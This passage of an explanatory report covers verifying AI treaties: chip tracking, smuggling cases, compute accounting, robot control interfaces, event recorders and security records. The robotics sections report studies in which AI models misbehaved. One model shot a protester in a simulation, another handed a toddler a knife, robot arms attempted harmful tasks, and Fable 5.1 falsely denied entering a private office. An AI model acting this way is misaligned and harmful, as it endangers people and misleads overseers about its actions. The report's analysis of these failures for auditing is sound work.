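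Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be difficult to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so no single building has to look big enough for the whole run. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

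### What inspectors do on site

Suppose a company declares a hall of 1,000 chips, eight to a server. Inspectors count the 125 servers, open some at random to check that each contains eight chips, and compare the serial numbers with the chipmaker's sales list. They put a numbered seal on each case that breaks if anyone opens the case, and point cameras at the doors to record anyone carrying a server out between visits. None of this needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could start immediately if they agreed to let foreign inspectors in.

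A smuggling case in the United States shows how a count of servers can go wrong. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) announced charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two other men. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the indictment. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. A recording from that December allegedly shows Willy Sun, a broker, and several others swapping the servers' serial-number stickers with a hair dryer the day before a government inspection. Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according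 to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Inspectors can guard against both tricks by switching on a random sample of the servers. On each one, they run a calculation that only a working chip of the declared type could finish in time, and read the serial number stored in the chip's electronics instead of the one on the sticker. Inspectors should also arrange their own lodging, because the indictment says that one auditor was staying with a buyer.

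Inspectors also have to trace the network cables, because the wiring determines what the chips can do together. Chips that train one model have to combine their gradients after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, this means exchanging about 20 gigabytes per step, while a long answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. At 10 megabits a second, the outside link could carry text for thousands of users, but one exchange of gradients would take more than four hours.

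This is one of the better ideas in the field because an inspector can check it without seeing any code. It has two limits. First, developers are working on training methods that exchange much less data, which is probably why the notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty tie the method to "the algorithms of 2025". Second, a group of 128 fast chips can do a fair amount of training on its own. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% use, it would reach 10²³ FLOP in 23 days.

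### Checking a chip from a distance

Visits are slow and governments dislike them, so researchers have looked for ways to check chips remotely through attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip. The regulator sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature identifies the chip.

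The delay before the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark server" in a known place sends the message and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

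300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km

away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A bad connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence. A slow answer, or none, is a reason to send an inspector.

The key is the weak point, because a smuggler who extracts it can load it into a cheap device in Singapore and send the chip to Shanghai. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. The method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A regulator would have to distinguish among hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

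Attestation can also cover the software on a chip. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to Converge Digest, it checks that chips run approved firmware (their built-in software) and collects measurements such as power draw and how busy each chip is. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

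The most ambitious proposal, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Any attempt to open the case would erase the processor's key. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it, but they would also have to trust the factory that builds the cases. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

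| Method | What it can show | How to defeat it | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building and how they are wired | Dummies, swapped stickers, chips kept elsewhere | Usable wherever a state lets inspectors in |
| Timed, signed reply | Roughly where a chip is | Extracting the key | Feasible, but not yet a legal requirement |
| Software attestation | Whether approved firmware is running and how busy the chip is | Breaking the chip's security, or disconnecting it | In commercial use |
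| Guarantee processor | What the chip computed | Opening the case without triggering the alarm | A proposal |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, compares ways of locating chips. It concludes that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible combination. It also says that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers. That would matter even more under a treaty, because China would probably not trust Nvidia's statements about American chips.

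The draft treaty's notes are stricter. They say chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so the agency would have to keep people on site continuously or have the chips switched off until the monitoring technology matures. That seems right for a site with tens of thousands of chips, but regular visits and seals would be enough for a university with 40. The draft allows this by letting the agency use different methods at different sites, including lighter ones at sensitive sites such as military data centres.

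### Compute accounting

A chip can be used for forbidden work even if it is in the right building with its seal intact. Auditors check for this through compute accounting, comparing a site's computing capacity with the work the developer declares it did there.

Take a company with 1,000 chips, as in the first section's example. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% use, they can do about 1.04×10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The company declares one training run in that month, of a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run needed

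6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6×10²³ FLOP.

About 4.4×10²³ FLOP is unaccounted for. Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It draft forbids any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The missing computation is more than four times the post-training limit. If the company secretly used it on the declared model, that model's total would also slightly exceed the training limit.

Scher and Thiergart do this kind of accounting in chip-hours. The developer has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. The company had 720,000 chip-hours that month, and the declared run took about 417,000 of them at 40% use, which leaves 303,000. A post-training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 69,000, so to rule one out, the company must account for at least 234,000 of the remaining hours. To show only that the declared run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP, it has to account for 26,000. How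 much an auditor needs to see therefore depends heavily on which limit she is checking.

The gap may well be innocent.

| Explanation | How much it could account for | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran at 23% instead of 40% | All of it | Time per training step, power readings |
| The program recalculated some results to save memory | Up to 2×10²³ | The training code |
| A first attempt failed after eight days | About 2.8×10²³ | Abandoned checkpoints, engineers' tickets |
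| The chips answered customers' requests | Any amount | Request logs, invoices |
| The company rented the chips out | Any amount | The lease, and the tenant's own declaration |

Training programs that run short of memory often discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which raises the usual six operations per parameter per token to about eight. A treaty should specify whether the extra two count towards its limits.

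Several of these explanations will usually be true at once, and a dishonest company would exaggerate each of them a little instead of inventing one big one. Auditors can rerun part of the declared work to measure how fast it runs. They can also check the electricity meter, because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. If the company says that its chips were idle for ten days, the meter should show low power use for those days. The meter is much less useful for telling one workload from another, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that auditors could classify a state's workloads by power draw alone.

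The 40% is also a guess, and it may be too low, which would make the auditor underestimate hidden work. A careful team might get 50% from the same machines. Many chips also do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An auditor who wants an upper limit on hidden work should assume that a skilled team did it.

### Records from the factory to the scrapyard

Compute accounting depends on the auditor knowing about all the chips. She learns about them from supply-chain records, which trace the parts of an AI system from their makers to their last owner. Hardware records cover production, sale, customs clearance, leasing and scrapping. Records for the finished product include a list of the outside models, software and data in it.

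Production records show how many chips a factory made. Auditors can check that number against deliveries from the suppliers of other parts. An H100, for example, carries five working stacks of a specialized memory that only a few companies make. If those companies delivered six million stacks for H100s and the chipmaker reports one million chips, then a million stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 200,000 more chips.

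Sales records identify the first buyer, which may be a front company. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. TSMC's books would have shown real orders from real customers, so an auditor who only added up the sales would have found nothing missing.

Customs records have a similar weakness. In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that looked valid. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The importing country's records help, since a shipment that left for Malaysia should appear in Malaysia's import records.

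Another good check on a buyer is whether it has enough electricity to run the hardware it orders. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that a Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Those servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has a few hundred. The seller could have asked where the firm planned to run them.

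Developers can use chips they don't own by leasing them from cloud providers. If a company declares its own 1,000 chips and rents 5,000 more in another country, inspectors can count every chip in its data hall and still miss most of its computing power. The auditor needs the cloud provider's records of who used which chips and for how many hours. She can then check that the customers declared the same hours.

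Scrapping records are easy to neglect. Chips fail, and companies replace old ones, but a chip they write off as broken may be repairable. The regulator should ask for the serial number of each scrapped chip and inspect at least some of the remains.

A bill of materials lists the outside components in a product. For an assistant that books clinic appointments, it might name an open-weight language model from another developer, a speech-recognition library and a purchased set of practice conversations, with the version of each. If somebody finds a backdoor in the language model, the regulator can look up every product that uses that model. An auditor can also use the data entries to identify suppliers and check their lineage records.

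The bill of materials also helps auditors account for compute. A company with 200 chips that sells a very capable model either got the model from someone else or trained it on chips it hasn't declared. If the bill lists an outside model, the auditor can compare the weights and ask the supplier whether it delivered them. However, the seller writes the bill and may leave components out, most likely those it had no right to use, such as a stolen model.

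### Balancing the books

With these records, a regulator can keep an account of chips much as a shop keeps an account of stock. Suppose a country's declared data centres held 50,000 chips at the start of the year. During the year, they received 12,000, scrapped 1,500 and transferred 4,000 to other countries. They should now have

50,000 + 12,000 − 1,500 − 4,000 = 56,500.

Inspectors count 56,100. The missing 400 are only 0.7% of the stock, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% use, in 90 days they could do

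400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78×10⁶ ≈ 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP,

which is more than the draft treaty allows for any training run. They would pass the limit on day 73.

Most gaps of this size probably have ordinary causes. A pallet may still be on a ship, a technician may have returned broken chips under warranty without telling the stock-keeper, or someone may have entered a delivery twice. Serial numbers make these cases easy to sort out, because the inspectors can list the 400 missing numbers and ask the manufacturer, the shippers and the repair shop about each one.

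A balance that matches the count exactly can be more dangerous than a discrepancy. If the operator had recorded 1,900 chips as scrapped but secretly kept 400 of them, the books would have shown 56,100, the same as the count. Each figure therefore needs a source outside the operator's control. The seller can confirm the 12,000 chips received, and the receiving country can confirm the 4,000 transferred. The opening figure of 50,000 is the hardest to check because it includes chips bought before anyone was tracking them.

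Auditors also have to count every site at the same time or seal the chips they have already counted. Otherwise, the operator could move chips overnight from a counted site to an uncounted one, and the auditors would count them twice.

The draft treaty's monitoring covers only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Fifteen of the example's chips would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so exempting small clusters seems safe for full training runs. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in just over six months.

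### How far the comparison with nuclear material holds

This method comes from nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping behind International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections. A nuclear plant declares its opening stock, receipts and removals. Inspectors measure what is left and call any difference "material unaccounted for". They use seals and cameras to avoid remeasuring everything at each visit. The draft treaty's notes compare AI chips to nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material as long as the IAEA can check that its use is peaceful, and a treaty member could keep its AI chips on similar terms.

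Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They come in whole numbers and each has its own serial number, so in principle a count of them has no error. Plutonium in a processing plant is a powder or a liquid, and every measurement of it has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the total could be off by 80 kilograms, which is ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

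The most important difference between chips and plutonium is that inspectors cannot tell from a count how chips have been used. Plutonium that is in the store when inspectors count it is not in a bomb, but a chip in the data hall may have spent the previous month training a forbidden model and will look exactly as it did before. Inspectors can also find physical traces of nuclear work by wiping a cloth over a surface and analysing the dust, whereas computing leaves no such residue on the chip. Even with a perfect count of chips, auditors therefore need compute accounting to establish what the chips were used for.

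A forbidden model is also easier to keep than a forbidden bomb. Once training ends, the developer can return the chips, pay the fine for the bookkeeping error and keep the model as a file that fits on a memory stick. Nuclear inspectors who find that plutonium is missing can hope to recover it, but an AI regulator has to notice missing chips before training ends. For the 400 chips in the example, that means within about ten weeks, so an annual count would be far too slow.

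Chips can also be used remotely over the internet, unlike plutonium. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve, whereas the dangerous quantity of plutonium has stayed about the same for decades. Scher and Thiergart list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification. The regulator would have to lower its thresholds regularly, and each reduction would bring in more sites to inspect.

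### A real chip balance in late 2026

The best public example of a chip balance concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to Grunewald, who relies largely on reporting by Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late in 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. At the speeds in the examples above, 50,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's training limit in 14 hours.

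Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it "counted every one". But Nvidia hasn't said how many it found on those later visits. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation.

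These statements might all be true if the chips moved between visits or if operators knew the servers under another company's name. A list of serial numbers with the place and date of each sighting would do much to settle the question. The auditor's independence is also a problem. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* that Nvidia was auditing its own customer, and that its chief executive had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. A regulator would want inspectors who don't work for the seller.

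Two other records have complicated Nvidia's account. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but import records show that Megaspeed brought in another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). It may have bought them from another seller, so a sales ban needs to be checked against customs data. AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's chips into servers, made the rack and is looking into the reports. When investigators know who made a machine, they can trace it forwards from its first sale.

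### The Senate hearing and what has changed

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling after long denying it. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found out Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. He also said Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain, and that it was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from media reports.

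For an auditor, the most useful part of the testimony would be the remark about the chips that Megaspeed didn't want examined, since it suggests where to look first. The admission does not include a figure for the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, however tangential. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

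CSET considers it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but says that the exact volume is unknown. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has mapped routes that include purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. One analyst, Grunewald, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Smuggling is a crime, while remote access has generally been legal, but the combined figure is the relevant one for a regulator concerned with training limits because both groups of chips can be used to train models equally well.

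US law has begun to address both routes. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The same day, it announced a rule on remote access, arguing that computing services from data centres in third countries could otherwise be used to bypass the restrictions, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

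Chip tracking is not yet mandatory. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence act. The chip industry's American trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests Foster is right that the basic technology is feasible.

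All these rules are meant to keep chips in the countries where American export controls permit them. An international regulator could use the same serial numbers, customs data and timed replies, but it would also have to find out what chips in permitted countries, including the United States, are computing. It would need production records for the chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves, because American sales and export records don't cover them.

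## Robot control interfaces and event recorders

An auditor can account for every chip and model file without knowing what the models are connected to. The same model can answer letters at one company and move a robot arm at another. To judge whether the arm is safe, the auditor has to inspect the control interface between the model and the arm. This interface consists of the commands the model may send, the sensor readings it receives, the limits that other devices enforce on its commands, and the emergency stop, which halts the machine regardless of the model's output.

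### One command from model to motor

Suppose a humanoid robot in a car factory has to move a metal bracket from a bin to a container. Its camera sends a picture to a model on a server in another country. Two seconds later, the robot receives the model's command to move its right hand to the container at one metre per second. A translation program on the robot converts the command into target angles for the arm's joints. A safety controller, a separate small computer, checks the targets against limits on speed, force and working area. The motors then drive the joints to the targets, and a sensor in each joint reports the angle it reached.

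Suppose a worker leaned over the container during the two-second delay. The model's answer was right for the picture it received. An auditor who shows the model that picture again will probably get the same harmless answer, and access to the weights won't help her. The danger comes from the delay, so the worker's safety depends on a device closer to the arm, such as a laser scanner wired to the safety controller.

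The distance the hand travels before it stops is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is its speed, t is the time before braking starts and a is the braking rate. At 1 metre per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, a scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds stops the hand within 0.2 metres. If only the model's next answer can stop it, two seconds later, the hand travels 2.1 metres.

Other faults can arise outside the model. The translation program might read millimetres as centimetres and move the hand ten times too far, or someone might raise the speed limit for a demonstration and forget to lower it. The developer's register of model versions would show no change in either case.

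### General models that control robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) reported a test of several general language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

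Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote during them. Those files then helped to control the robot. An auditor of such a robot should record the hashes of these files as well as the hash of the model file, because two robots with the same model file but different notes and code could behave differently.

Progress has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models now rank first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground sells evaluations, but Artificial Analysis' results also suggest that general models can now control robots well.

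*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's new vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

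Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the tasks took. If there were 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%, whereas 2,500 attempts would narrow the range to between 95% and 97%. An auditor would also ask how the other 4% of attempts failed, since dropping a bracket in the wrong container is less serious than hitting a worker.

An auditor should also check which model each safety result belongs to. Google published a test of whether robot models resist disguised harmful instructions, and reported 99.5% resistance. As the Chinese report points out, that score belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, not to the model that moved the robot arms at Mercedes.

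### Why a safe model can make an unsafe robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that testing a model alone can miss a hazard. The study tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates should not be expected in real homes. But a regulator who had seen only the written answers would have had little reason to investigate further.

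An auditor should also ask why a robot's control interface includes each command. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a test in which models had to deliver a package with a simulated robot that could also shoot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. GPT-5.6 could not have shot the protester if the robot had no gun.

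In a test called RoboHarm, researchers asked three models to carry out five dangerous tasks with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model refusing one task. If refused trials don't count as attempts, the arms attempted the task in at most 93% of trials, but *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a higher figure. The two articles may count different things, since an arm might start to move before the model refuses. A log of commands with exact times would show whether this happened.

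Popular AI concludes that the machine needs its own limits because a model's refusals are a weak barrier. That conclusion holds for speed, force and working area. But a safety controller that receives only joint angles can't detect a knife, and would let the robot carry one slowly to a toddler. Auditors therefore have to test the model and the machine together.

### What auditors would ask for

| Material | What it can show | How it could mislead |
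|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | Which commands the model may send and which sensors it reads | It leaves out maintenance commands that still work |
| Software versions | Which model, translation program and safety controller were running | It omits code the model wrote later |
| Limit settings | The highest speed and force, and the permitted area | Someone raises them after the visit |
| Live stop tests | How far the robot moves after a stop command | The operator tests it slowly and with empty hands |
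| Sensor and command data from an incident | What the robot received, did and could detect | The recorder has overwritten it, or its clocks disagree |

In a stop test, the auditor should choose when to trigger the stop, with the robot at full speed and carrying its heaviest permitted load. She should measure the stopping distance with her own camera and repeat the test with the network cable unplugged, in case the stop signal travels over the same connection as the model's answers. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually brake and then lose power safely, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. The specification therefore has to define "stopped", for instance as kneeling with the hands still, and she has to test that the robot reaches that state.

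An operator could load cautious settings for the test and restore the old ones afterwards. An auditor can catch this by returning unannounced and comparing the current settings with those she recorded earlier.

### Recorders in cars and robots

Car recorders are a working model for robots. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that stores when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. A separate event data recorder, under UN Regulation No. 160, stores data such as speed and braking around a crash. Investigators can use the two to work out whether the driver or the system was driving and what the car did, but not why the software did it.

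In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an event recorder for robots, which they called an "ethical black box." *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for these recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder can store each joint's target and actual position, sensor readings, camera frames, spoken or written commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's movements.

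Comparing target and actual positions is especially useful. If the target was safe but the hand went elsewhere, the auditor should look at the motors. If the target was dangerous, she should look at the model, the translation program and the limits. The recorded reasons are less trustworthy. In experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had, and position data would have shown that these denials were false.

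The draft has two weaknesses for an audit. Nearly all the operational data is optional, including joint positions and decisions, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. The draft's checksum can reveal accidental damage but isn't cryptographic, so a dishonest operator could alter a record and calculate a new checksum. A regulator would need to add a hash chain.

Storage is also limited, and the recorder overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. In the draft's format, the target and actual positions of 29 joints take about 930 bytes. At 100 records a second, that is 8 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte recorder would hold about four months of data. Adding ten camera frames a second, at 100 kilobytes each, cuts this to about 11 days. Aircraft recorders keep only 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation*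 (2020). A robot's recorder should therefore save a protected copy whenever somebody presses the emergency stop or the robot hits something unexpectedly.

### What the EU's Machinery Regulation will require

The ethical black box is only a proposal, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will make some records compulsory. It replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction from 14 January. Machines placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale, so many robots already in use will never need the new records. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software company Solid Sands, warns that some manufacturers underestimate how much they have to change.

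| Record | Machines covered | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Machines with control systems | Five years after the upload |
| Data on decisions by software-based safety systems | Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" | One year after collection |
| Technical documentation | All | At least ten years after the machine goes on the market |

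National authorities can obtain the two kinds of log only through a reasoned request, and only to check whether the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. They can also demand source code in the technical documentation if they need it for that check. The machine must identify its safety software at all times and collect evidence of any change to it, which would help an auditor catch an operator who switches settings between visits. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and a lost connection must not create a hazard.

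The one-year log has important gaps. A manufacturer could argue that a model with fixed weights isn't "self-evolving", although this would be harder to argue if the model writes its own control code. The log covers only the safety system's decisions, so it might show that the scanner detected nobody, but not why the model made the robot reach for a knife. The regulation also excludes weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

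The AI Act will not fill these gaps soon. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this year's amendment took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposed the change, Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards can't create new legal duties.

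### A bought model on someone else's robot

The Mercedes trial involved companies that had agreed to work together. Responsibility is much less clear when a firm buys access to a general model and connects it to a robot by itself. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes how Toloka, a data company, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a two-armed Trossen robot. When the model controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests. When it had to choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier one. OpenAI could not have predicted either result from the model alone, because Toloka had designed the interface.

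Suppose a similar robot injures a worker in a German warehouse in 2028. The firm that connected the model to the robot is the integrator.

| Company | Records it probably holds | Who could demand them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Model version, and the pictures and answers if it kept them | The EU's AI Office, for its supervision of the model |
| Integrator | Translation program, instructions to the model, limit settings | A national authority, if the integrator counts as the manufacturer |
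| Robot maker | Motor software, design documents | A national authority |
| Warehouse | Camera recordings, stop-button checks, accident report | Labour inspectors, under national law |

The integrator has the most important records, but its legal position is the least certain. It is the manufacturer if it sells the finished robot under its own name or builds it for its own use. If it only modified a robot already in service, it takes on a manufacturer's duties only for a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for new protective measures. An integrator could argue that its changes were foreseen, because the robot maker sells a programmable machine and must have expected customers to program it.

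The developer may not know that its model controls a robot, since a picture of a bin looks much the same whether a robot or a person sends it. The developer may also have no log of the requests. The Robot Report describes a version of Google's robot model that runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. When a model runs on the robot, the integrator may hold the only log, and possibly the only copy of the adapted weights.

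Even when both companies have logs, the auditor has to align them by time. If their clocks differ by two seconds, a robot hand moving at one metre per second could be two metres from where the auditor thinks it was when the command arrived. For this reason, the ethical black box draft has the recorder log both the robot's time and the recorder's own.

The simplest remedy would be to require whoever puts the robot into service to keep a complete record, including every answer from the model. The integrator's translation program already receives those answers, so it can log them without the developer's help. Auditors could then check that record against the developer's log, if there is one.

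An international auditor could not compel any of these companies today. The main proposals would help little, because the ISIA draft and the audits that Scholefield and colleagues recommend both concentrate on how developers build and manage models. That focus makes sense for preventing a catastrophe when one faulty robot can injure only the people near it, but less so once the same model controls robots in many countries, because a single bad update could make all of them dangerous on the same day.

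## Security records

Security records show who could have sent such an update to a fleet of robots, and who could have copied the model behind it. They cover the people, programs and suppliers that can reach a model's weights, and how well the company keeps everyone else out. Deployment logs record what the model did, such as the dental clinic's agent ordering syringes, but only security records can show that an engineer copied the agent's weights to a laptop.

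When an AI agent working inside the company that built it opens a file of model weights, it is both carrying out a task and using an access right. The access log therefore has to identify agents as well as people.

| Record | What an auditor can learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List of access rights | Which people, programs and suppliers can read or change the weights | It omits administrators who can give themselves access |
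| Access log | Who opened, copied or changed a file, and when | The thief used a colleague's login |
| Penetration-test report | What hired attackers managed to break into | The company kept its weakest systems out of the test |
| Intrusion reports | Which break-ins the company noticed, and what it did | Nobody noticed the worst one |
| Staff vetting records | Whose background the company checked, and when | They leave out contractors and suppliers' staff |
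| Register of known flaws | How long each flaw stayed open | Staff marked a flaw as closed without fixing it |

The register is the easiest of these to audit because an auditor can learn a lot from dates alone. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to treat a flaw as an emergency if it is on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities and attackers can reach it over a network. It also recommends fixing internet-facing applications within 24 hours after a working attack becomes available. An auditor can compare the date an attack became available with the date of the fix without learning how the attack works. Anthropic would have little reason to object to this standard, since it comes from its own advice.

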